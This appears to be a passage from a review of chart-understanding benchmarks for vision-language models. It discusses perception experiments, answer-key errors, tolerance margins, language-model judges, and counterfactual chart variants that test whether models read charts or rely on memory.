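Visualization researchers have long run one-factor experiments on people. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill asked people to estimate values drawn in different ways. According to the summary in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), accuracy was highest for positions along a common axis, followed by positions on separate axes, length, angle, area and colour.

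Mukherjee and Ren built EncQA to run similar comparisons on models. Its 2,076 generated charts combine six ways of drawing data with eight tasks, with at least 25 charts for each combination. They tested nine models, all now old. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent on two of the tasks.

| Task | Length | Position | Area | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value | 38 | 54 | 20 | 16 |
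| Find the largest or smallest | 99 | 93 | 96 | 100 |

GPT-4o could almost always pick out the largest circle but could rarely say what value it stood for. The effect of a visual feature depends on the task, and a researcher who varied only the feature would have missed this. The four columns also differ in more than the feature, because length and position come with an axis while area and lightness come with a legend. The low scores on the right could therefore reflect trouble with legends as much as trouble with area or lightness. Mukherjee and Ren attribute the difference to legends.

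The distribution of the generated values also affects these scores. EncQA's values come from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and a reading counts as correct if it is within 5% of the truth. By my arithmetic, answering "50" every time without looking at the chart would be right about 38% of the time. GPT-4o's scores on area and lightness are well below that. The narrow range may also explain why, to Mukherjee and Ren's surprise, the models' estimates of a chart's average from area or lightness were at least as close as their readings of single values. An average of five such values is rarely far from 50, so a rough estimate is usually close enough.

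The clearest one-factor result in EncQA concerns outliers. Some questions asked which colour or shape had an unusual number of points. Overall accuracy was around 50%, but the models were almost always right when the outlier had fewer points than the other categories and almost always wrong when it had more. This pattern would be very hard to find in collected charts, which seldom come with such questions. ChartQA has no questions about anomalies, or almost none.

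Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, redrew 1,000 small datasets as 14 types of chart and asked the same ten kinds of question about each. GPT-4o scored 85.0% on bar charts with printed values and 69.1% on pie charts with printed values. Zhang and colleagues then removed the printed values and varied which visual properties showed the data. When a bar's length, size and position all showed the value, GPT-4o scored 53.4%. When the bar's colour also showed the value, it scored 27.7%, even though the extra colour took no information away. Zhang and colleagues infer that models learn familiar types of chart and do not combine the basic visual elements freely. The drop fits this explanation, but an unfamiliar legend might also have distracted the model.

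Comparing models with people requires particular care over units. *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs* (Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) repeated several of Cleveland and McGill's experiments and reported that models were more accurate than people with bar and pie charts. The human scores from 1984 correspond to typical errors of about two percentage points for bar charts and four for pie charts. The models' average errors, such as 0.12 for Gemini 1.5 Flash on bars, seem to be on a scale from 0 to 1. That would make Gemini's error 12 percentage points and mean that people were more accurate than the models. The models' errors can hardly be in percentage points already, because the images were only 100 pixels wide and an error of 0.12 points would be much smaller than a pixel.

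### Do newer models have the same weaknesses?

*VisOnlyQA* (2024), a test of shapes, angles and sizes, found that leading models often failed where people were nearly perfect. Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, suggest that the simplest of these judgements are no longer hard. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two marks of the same kind, such as lines, one after the other, each alone on a white background with no axis or legend. They asked for a number to describe the size of the first mark, then a number for the second on the same scale.

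Their analysis uses Stevens's power law from the psychology of perception, which models the reported magnitude as *k* × *I*^α, where *I* is the true magnitude and *k* is a constant. If the exponent α is 1, doubling the true magnitude doubles the report, whereas at 0.88 doubling it multiplies the report by only 1.84. GPT-5.5's exponents were between 0.985 and 1.001 for length, area, angle and the density of a line pattern, and about 0.88 for lightness and the number of spikes on a shape.

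Colour scales gave negative exponents, from −0.53 to −0.75, so the reported values tended to fall as the data rose. On a grey scale where darker meant more, GPT-5.5 appeared to treat lighter as more. That is a different convention, not necessarily an error of perception, because the image did not show which end was high. The study covers one model and 48 trials for each kind of mark.

Vision-language models still struggle with tasks that involve many marks. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 30 of these models how many colours of point there were in each of 40 generated scatterplots. GPT-5.4 Pro scored highest, at 75%, while GPT-5.5 scored 72%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 45%. With 40 plots, these figures are uncertain by up to 15 points either way, so the ranking means little, but all of them are far from perfect. The plots contained the information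 needed to answer, since BEiT, an older image encoder with no language model attached, scored 92.5% after Athreya and Malladi fitted a simple formula to its output on separate plots.

GPT-5.5 still has part of this weakness. Its estimates of a single line's length are almost proportional to the actual length, but it miscounts the colours in about a quarter of simple scatterplots.

### From a decline to a claim about use

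When performance declines as one controlled feature changes, the experiment shows a limit for the models, prompts and image sizes tested, with every other feature held fixed. The same feature may matter more or less in other settings. A crowded legend might have no effect on accuracy in a large image but reduce it sharply in a small one, and researchers would have to vary both to find out. The number of combinations grows quickly, so most studies vary a few features and leave the rest at the plotting library's defaults. Athreya and Malladi left out axes and legends because adding them would have made the plots incomparable with the human experiments they drew on, and they warn that their results don't cover complete charts. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* goes further. Its subtitle calls on researchers to stop running studies of this kind and model visualizations as whole images.

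An experiment that changes only the number of lines in a chart can measure how accuracy falls as lines are added, but not how often this matters in practice. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly on charts with three lines and 60% on charts with nine. If 5% of the charts people use have nine lines and the rest have three, overall accuracy is about 93%. If half have nine lines, it is about 78%. The experiment measures accuracy on each kind of chart, but finding how common each kind is requires a count of the charts people use.

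In samples of 50 charts from scientific papers, Tang and colleagues found several panels in 58% of those from ChartMuseum and 54% of those from CharXiv, so a model that does worse with extra panels would do worse on many scientific figures. But by Mukherjee and Ren's count, 81% of ChartQA's questions can be answered from text in the image, so even a severe weakness in judging area or shade would lower a model's score there only slightly. Test-makers chose the charts in all three collections, so the mix may not match what users upload.

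## How certain are the answers?

Every accuracy figure in these experiments depends on an answer key, and a mistake in the key means that a model's correct reading of the chart is marked wrong. A generator computes its key, so adding a question takes almost no work, while for most collected charts someone has to read the answer off the image.

### Answers that people read off

ChartMuseum gives an idea of how long it takes people to write and check questions. Thirteen computer science researchers picked charts and wrote a question and a short answer for each. The study's first author, who had written none of the questions, answered each one independently and resolved any disagreement by discussing it with the writer. Tang and colleagues estimate that each item took 20 minutes on average, with ten spent finding the chart and writing the question, five reviewing it and five revising it. The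 1,162 items took about 400 hours. At that pace, PlotQA's 28.9 million questions would take about 9.6 million hours.

Even this much care leaves some doubt. When groups of three annotators answered 100 questions that other people had written, their majority answer matched the key 93% of the time. The other 7% could be the annotators' mistakes or errors in the key, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

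For ChartQA, Masry and colleagues had one crowd worker write a question and its answer, and another answer the same question. The two answers matched exactly 61.04% of the time. Some mismatches were only typos or formatting ("3$" against "3 dollars"), and after allowing for these, agreement was 78.55% in 500 pairs that the team checked by hand. The published answers should be more reliable than that, because the team resolved mismatches by hand. But they accepted matching answers as correct, and two workers can misread a chart in the same way.

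Agreement between annotators is also limited when the answer is a judgement. For Misviz, Tonglet and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 on design flaws, 0.71 on naming the chart type and 0.78 on confirming that a chart had no flaw. They measured each figure on just 30 charts, so the differences are rough.

Some collected charts come with their data, so no one has to estimate the values by eye. *PlotGround* (2026) has 1,119 questions about figures from 1,066 biology preprints and uses the source data the scientists deposited. While checking the questions, people found eight figures whose plotted values disagreed with that data. An answer key computed from the deposited data would mark correct readings of those figures wrong. A generator that draws charts directly from its own table avoids this mismatch.

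### What audits have found

*DatBench* (DatologyAI team, 2026) audited 33 test sets for vision-language models. It ran 27 models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and picked out the questions that every model missed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then received each of these questions with its official answer and judged whether the answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the image needed to be sharper. The table gives the results for charts and tables. *ChartQAPro* (2025) is a harder successor to ChartQA, and MME-RealWorld uses high-resolution images.

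| Test set | Questions | Missed by every model | Discarded by the judge | Discarded, as share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, descriptive | 4,000 | 37 | 17 | 0.4% |
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 36 | 1.4% |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 1,000 | 69 | 23 | 2.3% |
| MME-RealWorld, diagrams and tables | 5,933 | 577 | 307 | 5.2% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |

The last column is an imperfect comparison of quality because the judge examined 2% of ChartQA and 36% of ChartQAPro, so a harder set had more chances to lose questions. The audit also misses a wrong answer in the key if even one model gives the same wrong answer. It can discard good questions too, because the DatologyAI team told the judge to be strict, accepting that it will sometimes mistake specialized reasoning for a defect. This may have affected ChartQAPro, since some of its questions are deliberately unanswerable.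 The judge called 190 of ChartQAPro's answers incorrect, about 10% of the set, and most of the other discards were for ambiguity.

The middle columns matter more for comparing strong models. Of the 57 ChartQA questions that every model missed, the judge rejected nearly two thirds. As models get better, faulty questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors, so a one-point gain near the top of an old test is weak evidence of better chart reading.

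Smaller audits have found other faults in questions about collected charts. *ChartREG++* (2026) reports on a set derived from ChartQA in which a model has to point at the part of the chart that supports the answer. Some line charts had the target marked in the wrong place, and some questions mentioned things the chart did not show, such as Welsh GDP. Questions that a model writes from accompanying text are especially prone to this second fault. Masry and colleagues had a language model write part of ChartQA from the summaries published with the charts, and one question was "What province includes Cape Town?" They filtered out questions whose answers did not appear in the chart's data table, then checked 1,250 of the rest by hand and found 86.64% complete, answerable and correct. Afterwards, they cleaned the test questions by hand.

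Published audits of generated sets tend to check the images more than the answers, as the inspection of ChartNet did. *ChartAttack* (2026), a study of misleading charts made by language models, does check answers. It pairs the correct answer to each question with the wrong answer a misled reader would give. Of 17,300 such pairs, 393 (2.3%) failed the audit. In 87 of these, one answer was a number and the other was text. In the other 306, the "wrong" answer was so close to the correct one that the marking rule would have accepted it.

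*ChartGalaxy++* (2026) gives error rates for chart annotations before human correction. Two experts compared the annotations with the images and found errors in 0.39% of the transcribed pieces of text, 0.12% of those containing digits, and 3.1% of the descriptions of what each element was for. Errors were about eight times as common in the descriptions as in the transcriptions. A generator that works from a table and a template needs neither transcription nor interpretation, but one that has a language model write questions depends on interpretation.

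### True of the data, missing from the picture

An answer computed from a table can be exact even when people can't read it precisely from the chart. PlotQA's software computed the answers from real data, but people got only 80.47% right when Methani and colleagues gave them a small part of the test. Most of the errors were in numerical precision, even though the marking rule allowed a 5% margin. In most of these cases the answer key was presumably correct, but people could not read the value from the image precisely enough.

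Sometimes the information needed to answer a question is not in the image. The checklist that Kondic and colleagues gave to their filtering model for ChartNet covers charts with missing bars and charts whose legend entries all have the same colour. In each case the plotting code runs and the table is intact. A readable chart can also become harder to read when its data change. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the question asks in which month a line peaks. The original chart labels that month on its axis, but in one redrawn version the peak moves to an unlabelled month, so the reader has to work out its name from the neighbouring labels. Only one of the models shown did so correctly.

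Jiang and colleagues audited their redrawn versions of 98 ChartMuseum charts, with 142 questions, before changing any data. They judged that every question was still answerable and that 138 were about as hard as before. This supports the redrawing, but this audit doesn't cover the ten charts with new data that each question then gets, any of which could have a hidden label or two lines too close together. They also left out 14 of their 335 source charts, including two whose values were too dense to recover from the pixels.

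The question behind a computed answer can also be ambiguous. In the worked example, the computed answer to "By how much did B exceed A in Q3?" is 25, but "66%" is also a reasonable reply, since 63 is 66% more than 38. Someone writing a question for one chart might notice this and add "in units", but a template repeats the ambiguity in every item before anyone notices.

A mistake in a template or plotting function makes thousands of generated questions wrong in the same way, whereas a crowd worker who misreads a bar spoils only one. Averaging over many items does not reduce this shared error. However, checking a few items from each template will usually expose the mistake, and one edit then corrects all the affected questions.

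Sets in which a language model writes separate code for each item lose this advantage. Liu and colleagues run a script to keep arithmetic errors out of ChartVerse, but a script can run without error and still add up the wrong column. The review guide for *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025), a test made of misleading charts, lists the test's common faults, including wrong answers marked as correct and questions that do not fit the chart. In *Chartographer*, GPT-5.2 wrote the function that calculates each answer, and the pipeline ran the function before using it, which catches crashes. Where a person has already answered the question for the original chart, a test-maker can also compare that answer with the function's answer on the unchanged data.

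### How wide should the margin be?

Test-makers use a margin because nobody can read an unlabelled bar exactly. The usual rule, relaxed accuracy, is the 5% margin used in the worked example. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) writes it as follows, where *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the model's answer:

|*y* − *ŷ*| / max(|*y*|, 10⁻⁸) ≤ 0.05

The tiny number prevents division by zero, but it also means that almost no answer except zero passes when the true value is zero. On a chart of profits that runs from −10 to 10, for example, reading a point on the zero line as 0.1 fails.

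The same problem affects all short bars. On an axis from 0 to 100 drawn over 400 pixels, one pixel is 0.25 units. A one-pixel error is therefore 5% of a bar with the value 5, but only 0.3% of a bar with the value 80. The table converts three margins into pixels.

| True value | Height of the bar | ±5% of the value | ±2% of the value | ±1% of the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.4 pixels | 4 pixels |
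| 20 | 80 pixels | 4 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 80 | 320 pixels | 16 pixels | 6.4 pixels | 4 pixels |

With a 2% margin, even a perfect reader can't measure the shortest bar accurately enough to pass. If the software draws the top of each bar at a whole pixel, a bar of 5.12 looks the same as a bar of 5, so a perfect reader answers "5", which is 2.3% off, and fails. For the tallest bar, the 5% margin is so wide that a rough estimate would pass.

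Questions about differences are stricter still, because the answer carries the errors from both readings while the margin is a percentage of a smaller number. In Q4 of the worked example, A sold 61 units and B sold 58. The difference is 3, so the 5% margin is 0.15 units, or 0.6 pixels on this axis. A reader who is one pixel out on one bar and exactly right on the other gets 3.25 or 2.75 and fails, despite reading both bars to within half a per cent.

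The same rule can also be too lenient. On an axis that runs from 1,000 to 1,010, a 5% margin is about 50 units, five times the range of the axis, so any value on the axis passes. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that a blanket 5% margin also accepts the year 1995 when the answer is 2008. It would accept any year from 1908 to 2108.

*PlotGround* reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 24 points when the error margin tightened to 2%, and attributes the drop to models' limited numerical precision. This is probably mostly right, but some of the drop may come from marks so close to the axis that 2% of their value is less than a pixel. Separating the two causes would require the height of each mark in pixels.

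Researchers have tried several fixes. *EvoChart* labels each question "strict" or "flex". Strict questions ask for a value printed on the chart and accept only the exact value, while flex questions ask for a value the reader has to estimate and allow a 5% margin. *ChartQAPro* allows a 5% margin for numbers but requires an exact match for years. Both rules stop a model from getting credit for a wrong year, and *EvoChart*'s also stops it from getting credit for misreading a printed number, but neither helps with short bars.

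A margin of 1% of the axis range gives every bar in the table four pixels of leeway, so the difficulty no longer depends on height. However, a reading of 4 or 6 then passes for a bar of 5, a 20% error that might matter to someone comparing two small quantities. The margin also has to suit the scale. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000 drawn over 400 pixels, each pixel multiplies the value by about 1.023 at any height, so a relative margin is the natural choice, though a 2% margin would be less than one pixel.

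Tang and colleagues avoided error margins, arguing that they can make a test unreliable because some questions need an exact answer. Every ChartMuseum question has a single correct answer, and where a chart has no printed values, the question asks for a comparison, such as which line is highest in a given year. They also required at least four possible answers, to make guessing harder, and excluded "why" and "how" questions and questions that combine two queries.

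ChartMuseum therefore cannot test whether a model can estimate a value from an axis, which is an ordinary use of a chart. Pixel resolution also limits comparisons, since bars of 60.0 and 60.1 have the same height on the axis above. ChartMuseum relies on the reviewer's independent answer to guard against such pairs. A generator needs an explicit rule, such as asking which of two bars is taller only when they differ by at least five pixels.

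### Language models as markers

When a second language model does the marking, there is another place where a right answer can turn into a lost mark.

Checks against human markers have mostly been small, like the one on 400 CharXiv questions described earlier. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test of 402 table images collected from the web, used GPT-5.2 as the judge and compared its marks with people's on four random samples of 50 replies. They agreed 96% of the time, give or take 2 points.

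A judge's 4% error rate matters more if the errors favour some models over others. If the judge is wrong about 4% of good answers and 4% of bad ones, a model that is right 68% of the time would score 66.6%, and one that is right 5% of the time would score 8.6%. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order. If the judge marks some models' replies more leniently than others', the order can change, and an overall agreement rate would not reveal this. In *WildTableBench*, four leading models scored between 45.7% and 49.4%, so a small bias could reorder them. One of them, GPT-5.2, had also drafted some of the questions, but any resulting bias is probably limited, since people rewrote or substantially revised more than 95% of the questions and checked all the reference answers.

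Jiang and colleagues compared their judge with others by having three models mark the same 25,560 replies. Each pair of models agreed on 98.05% to 98.21% of them. The average score on the original charts ranged from 45.0% to 45.8% depending on the judge, so the choice of judge hardly matters for their conclusions. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because three language models can share a mistake. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people validate the judge independently.

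Their instructions to the judge also allow a sensible margin of error. Dates, names and categories must match, but a value read from an axis may differ from the correct answer if the two are visually indistinguishable at the chart's resolution. This would solve the short-bar problem if the judge had the chart, but it receives only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, so it has to estimate how far apart the two values would be in the image. A script could calculate the margin in pixels for each item from the axis limits and image size in the plotting code.

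## Do models read the chart, or remember and guess?

Even a perfect answer key doesn't show how a model reached the right answer. A model can answer a chart question correctly in at least three ways without judging any bars or lines. It can copy the answer from text printed on the chart. It can draw on its training data, which may include the facts the chart shows or the chart and its question. Or it can exploit patterns in the questions, such as a template whose answer is nearly always "yes".

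Models can sometimes answer questions about collected charts without reading the marks, mainly because publishers often print the values and the data describe the real world, which models may already know about. A generator can leave the values off and choose the data at random, so that no model can know in advance that B outsold A by 25 units in Q3. But many generated charts don't use random data, so prior knowledge can still help. PlotQA plots real rainfall and fertility figures, and numbers invented by a language model are probably plausible, such as ice-cream sales that peak in summer. Developers can also train on a generated test once it is public, although test-makers can then generate new items with a different seed.

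Regularities in the questions mostly affect generated charts, because programs fill in templates while people tend to write a new question for each chart. CharXiv is one exception, since its charts come from scientific papers but 9,292 of its questions come from 19 templates.

### Text printed on the chart

Reading the "63" printed above a bar is a good way to read a chart, and is a shortcut only when the test is meant to show that a model can judge the bar's height. Tang and colleagues measured how well a model could answer chart questions from printed text alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list all the text in each chart, such as the title, caption and printed values, without seeing the question. It could note colours but was not allowed to estimate unlabelled values. The same model then answered the questions from this list, without the image. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

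| Test | From the extracted text | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 74.1 | 87.4 |
| ChartMuseum | 15.2 | 61.3 |

This shows that a model could score in the seventies on ChartQA without the bars, so a score of that size is weak evidence that it can read unlabelled marks. Claude may still use the bars when it can see them. The text-only score also includes answers the model knew or guessed, because the test does not separate these from answers it read.

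ChartMuseum's low text-only score is partly due to how its makers chose the questions. Of the 1,000 in the test set, they labelled 510 as mainly visual and only 123 as answerable almost entirely from text. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 87.8% of the text questions and 53.3% of the visual ones right, whereas people got 56 of 57 visual questions right. Some models also tried to treat visual questions as text questions. In a sample of 50 errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16% involved a poor strategy, often trying to work out exact values when comparing by eye would have been enough.

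When a chart's printed labels contradict its bars, models can rely on the labels. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025) found this in pilot tests for *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, in which they asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini to turn charts into data tables. They therefore removed the value labels from the charts in their main experiment.

### Regularities in the questions

The simplest check for guessable questions is to ask them without the chart. When Wang and colleagues did this with CharXiv's questions and told GPT-4o to make a reasonable guess, it got 19.9% of the templated questions right and 10.8% of the reasoning questions, which people had selected or written for particular charts. It did much better on one small category, in which the answer was a general phrase that need not appear in the chart. It scored 39.4% there, higher than 11 of the 24 models that saw the charts.

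A model can also learn patterns specific to one test from its training set. Wang and colleagues tested seven open models, which their developers had trained on DVQA and ChartQA, on two modified versions of the test questions. The first version had new questions about the same charts, and it produced SPHINX V2's fall to 28.7%, mentioned earlier. The second kept the types of question but replaced the charts with scientific ones of similar visual complexity. Most of the open models did much worse on both versions.

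The commercial models scored about the same on the new questions as on the old ones, which suggests that harder questions don't explain the other models' drop. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation that the training and test sets were too alike. The results with new charts are harder to interpret because the style, topic and data all changed together. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results are best taken as a warning about training on data closely related to the test.

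A more recent benchmark, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), keeps each image fixed and changes only the question. It uses 540 images from 21 existing tests, including 120 images in a category for charts and other graphics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. It based three on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and wrote the fourth from the image alone. All 11 models tested did worse on the new questions, and worst on the image-only ones. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, scored 50.2% on the original questions and 15.9% on the image-only ones.

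Singla and colleagues attribute the differences to how far each wording lets a model answer from remembered text patterns, but their own control makes this doubtful. Without the image, InternVL3.5-8B got only 6.7% of the original questions right, so losing the help of the wording cannot explain a drop of 34 points. The new questions were probably just harder. Claude rated the difficulty of the original questions at 2.50 out of 5 and the image-only ones at 4.07. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini wrote for the image-only questions, a high error rate even for model-written questions.

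The control is still useful evidence that guessing from the wording contributes little. None of the six open models tested scored above 9.4% on any set of questions. That figure may be slightly too low if some models declined to answer, as GPT-4 tended to do in Hong and colleagues' experiment until they removed the option. Singla and colleagues did not run the control on commercial models because of the cost. Their scores for the stronger models should also be treated with caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6's category scores on the image-only questions average about 48%, but its reported overall score is 31.6%. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six open models in the control, has a category average of about 48% and a reported overall score of 42.0%. The two figures agree for the other five open models.

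### Memory of published charts

Visualization researchers met the problem of memory when they gave models a test designed for people. The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, published in 2017, has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 kinds of chart. In a pilot, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-4 consistently gave the published answers to some questions. They redrew every chart in a similar style with randomized values, which they adjusted by hand where a question needed a visible trend. They also made sure that every correct answer differed from the published one, so a model that repeated the published answer would be wrong.

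Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini each question 120 times. When asked which Asian country had the fastest internet, GPT-4 was right 0% of the time and Gemini 1%, though random guessing among the four options would score 25%. People had scored 98% on the original. Scores this far below chance mean that the models kept choosing particular wrong answers. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on prior knowledge. Systematic misreading could also produce such scores, but is a less natural explanation for a question about a familiar fact.

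*Charts-of-Thought* (Das, Tarun and Mueller, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and found much less reason to think that memory had raised their scores. GPT-4.5 did answer nine of the original questions in the exact words of the published answers. But models relying on memory should do better on the published charts than on redrawn ones, and none did much better. Scores had a maximum of 53 and included a penalty for guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50.17 on the original version and 49.44 on the redrawn one, and GPT-4.5 scored 34.33 and 35.67. Gemini 2.0 Pro did much better on the redrawn version, scoring 42.78 compared with 33.50 on the original.

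The prompt may have contributed to this result. Das and colleagues used only one prompt for the comparison, which had the model write the chart's values into a table, check them and answer from the table. A model that follows those steps has less opportunity to rely on memory than one that answers immediately. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) also reports a notable improvement in newer models, and its title contradicts the doubt expressed in the title of Hong and colleagues' paper.

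### Rebuilding charts so that the data can change

Redrawing 12 charts by hand is manageable, but a test with hundreds of charts needs a faster method. Jiang and colleagues automated most of the work in *Chartographer*. They began with 462 questions sampled from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum, and kept 440 of them, about 321 charts. For each one the procedure was as follows:

1. *Rebuild the chart.* GPT-5.2 looks at the image and writes two things: a structured record of the data, and a plotting function that draws that data in the original's layout and style. Keeping them apart means that the data can change while the design stays fixed.
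2. *Check the rebuild.* The model compares the new image with the original, lists the differences and revises its work, up to five times. Difficult cases go to one of four human reviewers, all authors of the paper, who can approve or reject them.
3. *Change the data.* GPT-5.2 writes a script that produces new data for the same chart. Its instructions ask for real changes in the values, rankings or trends, and not just small random shifts. Running it with ten seeds gives ten counterfactual charts, or variants, which have the original design and new data.
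4. *Recompute the answer.* A second script calculates the answer from the current data. The question keeps its wording unless the new data make it unanswerable, in which case a minimal edit is allowed.

Each task therefore has 12 images: the original, the rebuilt chart with the original data, and the ten variants. The 142 ChartMuseum tasks have 142 originals, 142 rebuilds and 1,420 variants. The original and its rebuild form a matched pair, with the same content and question but drawn differently. *Original accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on the original charts. *Reconstruction accuracy* is the same share for the rebuilt charts, and *variant accuracy* is the same share for all the variants.

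If a model reads the charts, all three accuracy scores should be about the same, provided that redrawing the charts does no harm and the new data are no harder. Jiang and colleagues tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and six open ones. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Charts from | Models | Original | Rebuilt, same data | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
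| ChartQA | Commercial | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 |
| ChartQA | Open | 83.1 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| CharXiv | Open | 35.2 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 27.5 | 26.7 | 23.5 |

The commercial models scored 12 points lower on ChartMuseum's variants than on its originals. GPT-5.4 fell from 70.4% to 55.4%. The difference was statistically significant for seven of the nine commercial models. On ChartQA the drop was three points, and on CharXiv the commercial models did slightly better on the variants.

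CharXiv's result depends on whether the variants are compared with the original charts or with the rebuilt ones, which were easier for the models. Compared with the rebuilt charts, the variants were a little harder there too. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the rebuilt images were easier because they were clean and sharp, while some originals were blurry copies from the web or from documents. They tested this on five OpenAI models by shrinking the rebuilt images to 75% and 50% of their width and height. Average accuracy was 51.4% on the originals, 53.5% on the full-size rebuilds, 51.3% at 75% size and 51.1% at 50%.

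The pattern fits their suspicion, but the evidence is thin. A difference of 2.1 points is three answers per model. They also ran the test on ChartMuseum, where rebuilding had barely improved the commercial models' scores, and not on CharXiv, where it had raised them by nearly six points.

### Correct, noisy and stale answers

A model may fail on variants of tasks it solved and succeed on variants of tasks it missed, and an average can hide these opposite changes. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the tasks that a model had answered correctly with the original chart. They sorted its answers to the variants into three groups. A *correct update* is the right answer for the new data. A *stale prediction* is a wrong answer that repeats the model's original answer. A *noisy update* is any other wrong answer. The figures are in per cent.

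| Charts from | Models | Correct | Noisy | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 92.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 72.6 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3 | 37.8 | 14.9 |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 57.9 | 32.7 | 9.4 |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0 | 43.2 | 15.8 |

Noisy updates were the most common error in every row, which is what misreading would produce. One CharXiv chart has a staircase-shaped line, and the question asks how many steps separate two points. Three models correctly answered four for the original chart, but answered ten, four and five for a variant with six steps.

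In ChartMuseum, commercial models that had solved the original got 78.7% of the variants right when the question was about text and 46.0% when it was about visual marks. In one text example, after the seat counts printed on a chart of political parties changed, all the models shown switched their answers from 47 to 72.

Stale predictions look more like memory. One ChartMuseum chart shows the ages at which people do various activities, and the question is which "time waster" lasts longest. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose watching television. They gave the same answer for a variant in which another activity lasted longer, and GPT-5.4's two explanations were nearly identical. The models answered each chart separately, so they could not have been copying their earlier replies. The answer may have come from training, from general knowledge about television, or from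 looking at a similar picture in the same way. Gemini did take something from the new image, because it put the start of television-watching at about age six in the original and age four in the variant.

Jiang and colleagues compared the explanations more widely by having a language model score, from 0 to 100, how much the explanation for a variant reused specific claims from the explanation for the original. GPT-5.4 averaged 89.1 for stale predictions and 59.2 for noisy updates, and two other models showed similar gaps. But two explanations that end in the same answer will naturally share claims, whatever the reason for the answer.

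Some stale predictions must also be coincidences. ChartMuseum questions have at least four possible answers. If a question has exactly four and the right one changes, a model that picks at random among the three wrong ones will repeat its old answer a third of the time. With ten possible answers, it would do so one time in nine. About 22% of the commercial models' wrong answers on ChartMuseum were stale, which falls between these two rates. Without knowing how many plausible answers each question has, we cannot tell from the stale rate how much memory contributed.

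### Luck, harder charts or memory?

Looking only at tasks that a model solved the first time can also make it seem worse on variants than it is, because some of those successes were lucky. Suppose a model can reliably answer half the tasks and has a one-in-four chance on each of the others. It will get 62.5% of the originals right, and a fifth of those successes will be lucky guesses. On equally difficult variants of the tasks it solved, it will get only 85% right, even though it reads the new charts just as well as the old ones. Its accuracy on variants of all the tasks will still be 62.5%, because lucky successes on the tasks it first missed make up the difference.

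To check whether their results were due to luck, Jiang and colleagues ran five OpenAI models twice more on all the ChartMuseum originals and variants. In the first run, they had found 321 cases where a model answered the original correctly but got at least one of its ten variants wrong. In 216 of these (67.3%), the model again got the original right and at least one variant wrong in both later runs. Every model was less accurate on the variants than on the originals in all three runs.

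The repeat runs show that the overall drop is stable and that most of the first successes were not flukes. They are weaker evidence about the failures, because one wrong answer across ten variants is enough to count as a failure to generalize. The five models had answered about 365 originals correctly, and nearly nine in ten of those successes counted as failures by this standard. A model that got each variant right 90% of the time would get at least one of ten wrong about 65% of the time. The wrong variant could also differ from run to run.

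The reconstruction control gives a better idea of how many answers change because of luck and redrawing. Across all 15 models, 959 answers to the ChartMuseum originals were correct, and 215 of these became wrong when the models saw the same data in a rebuilt chart. Another 213 answers went from wrong to right. The table compares these changes with those for the variants, and its last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures for each model.

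| Charts from | Correct answers to originals | Wrong on the rebuilt chart, same data | Wrong on the variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 1,985 | 4.6% | about 10% |
| CharXiv | 1,102 | 17.4% | about 33% |
| ChartMuseum | 959 | 22.4% | about 45% |

In each set, redrawing the chart with the same data produced roughly half as many failures as changing the data did. The failures on the redrawn charts cannot be due to new data.

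Some of the remaining failures are also not evidence against the models. Choosing the tasks that a model solved favours charts whose data made the question easy. For example, it is easy to tell which line ends highest when the lines end far apart. New data will often make the same question harder. This probably explains why, on CharXiv, the failure rate on solved tasks nearly doubled although the variants as a whole were only slightly harder than the rebuilt charts.

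For these reasons, the drop over all tasks is the better evidence. On ChartMuseum the commercial models scored 57.1% on the rebuilt charts and 44.7% on the variants, and neither lucky first answers nor redrawing can explain the drop. Either the variants were harder or the models had an advantage on the original data, such as having seen the chart before. The reconstruction control cannot separate these explanations, because a rebuilt chart has the same question and answer as the original, so a remembered answer is still correct.

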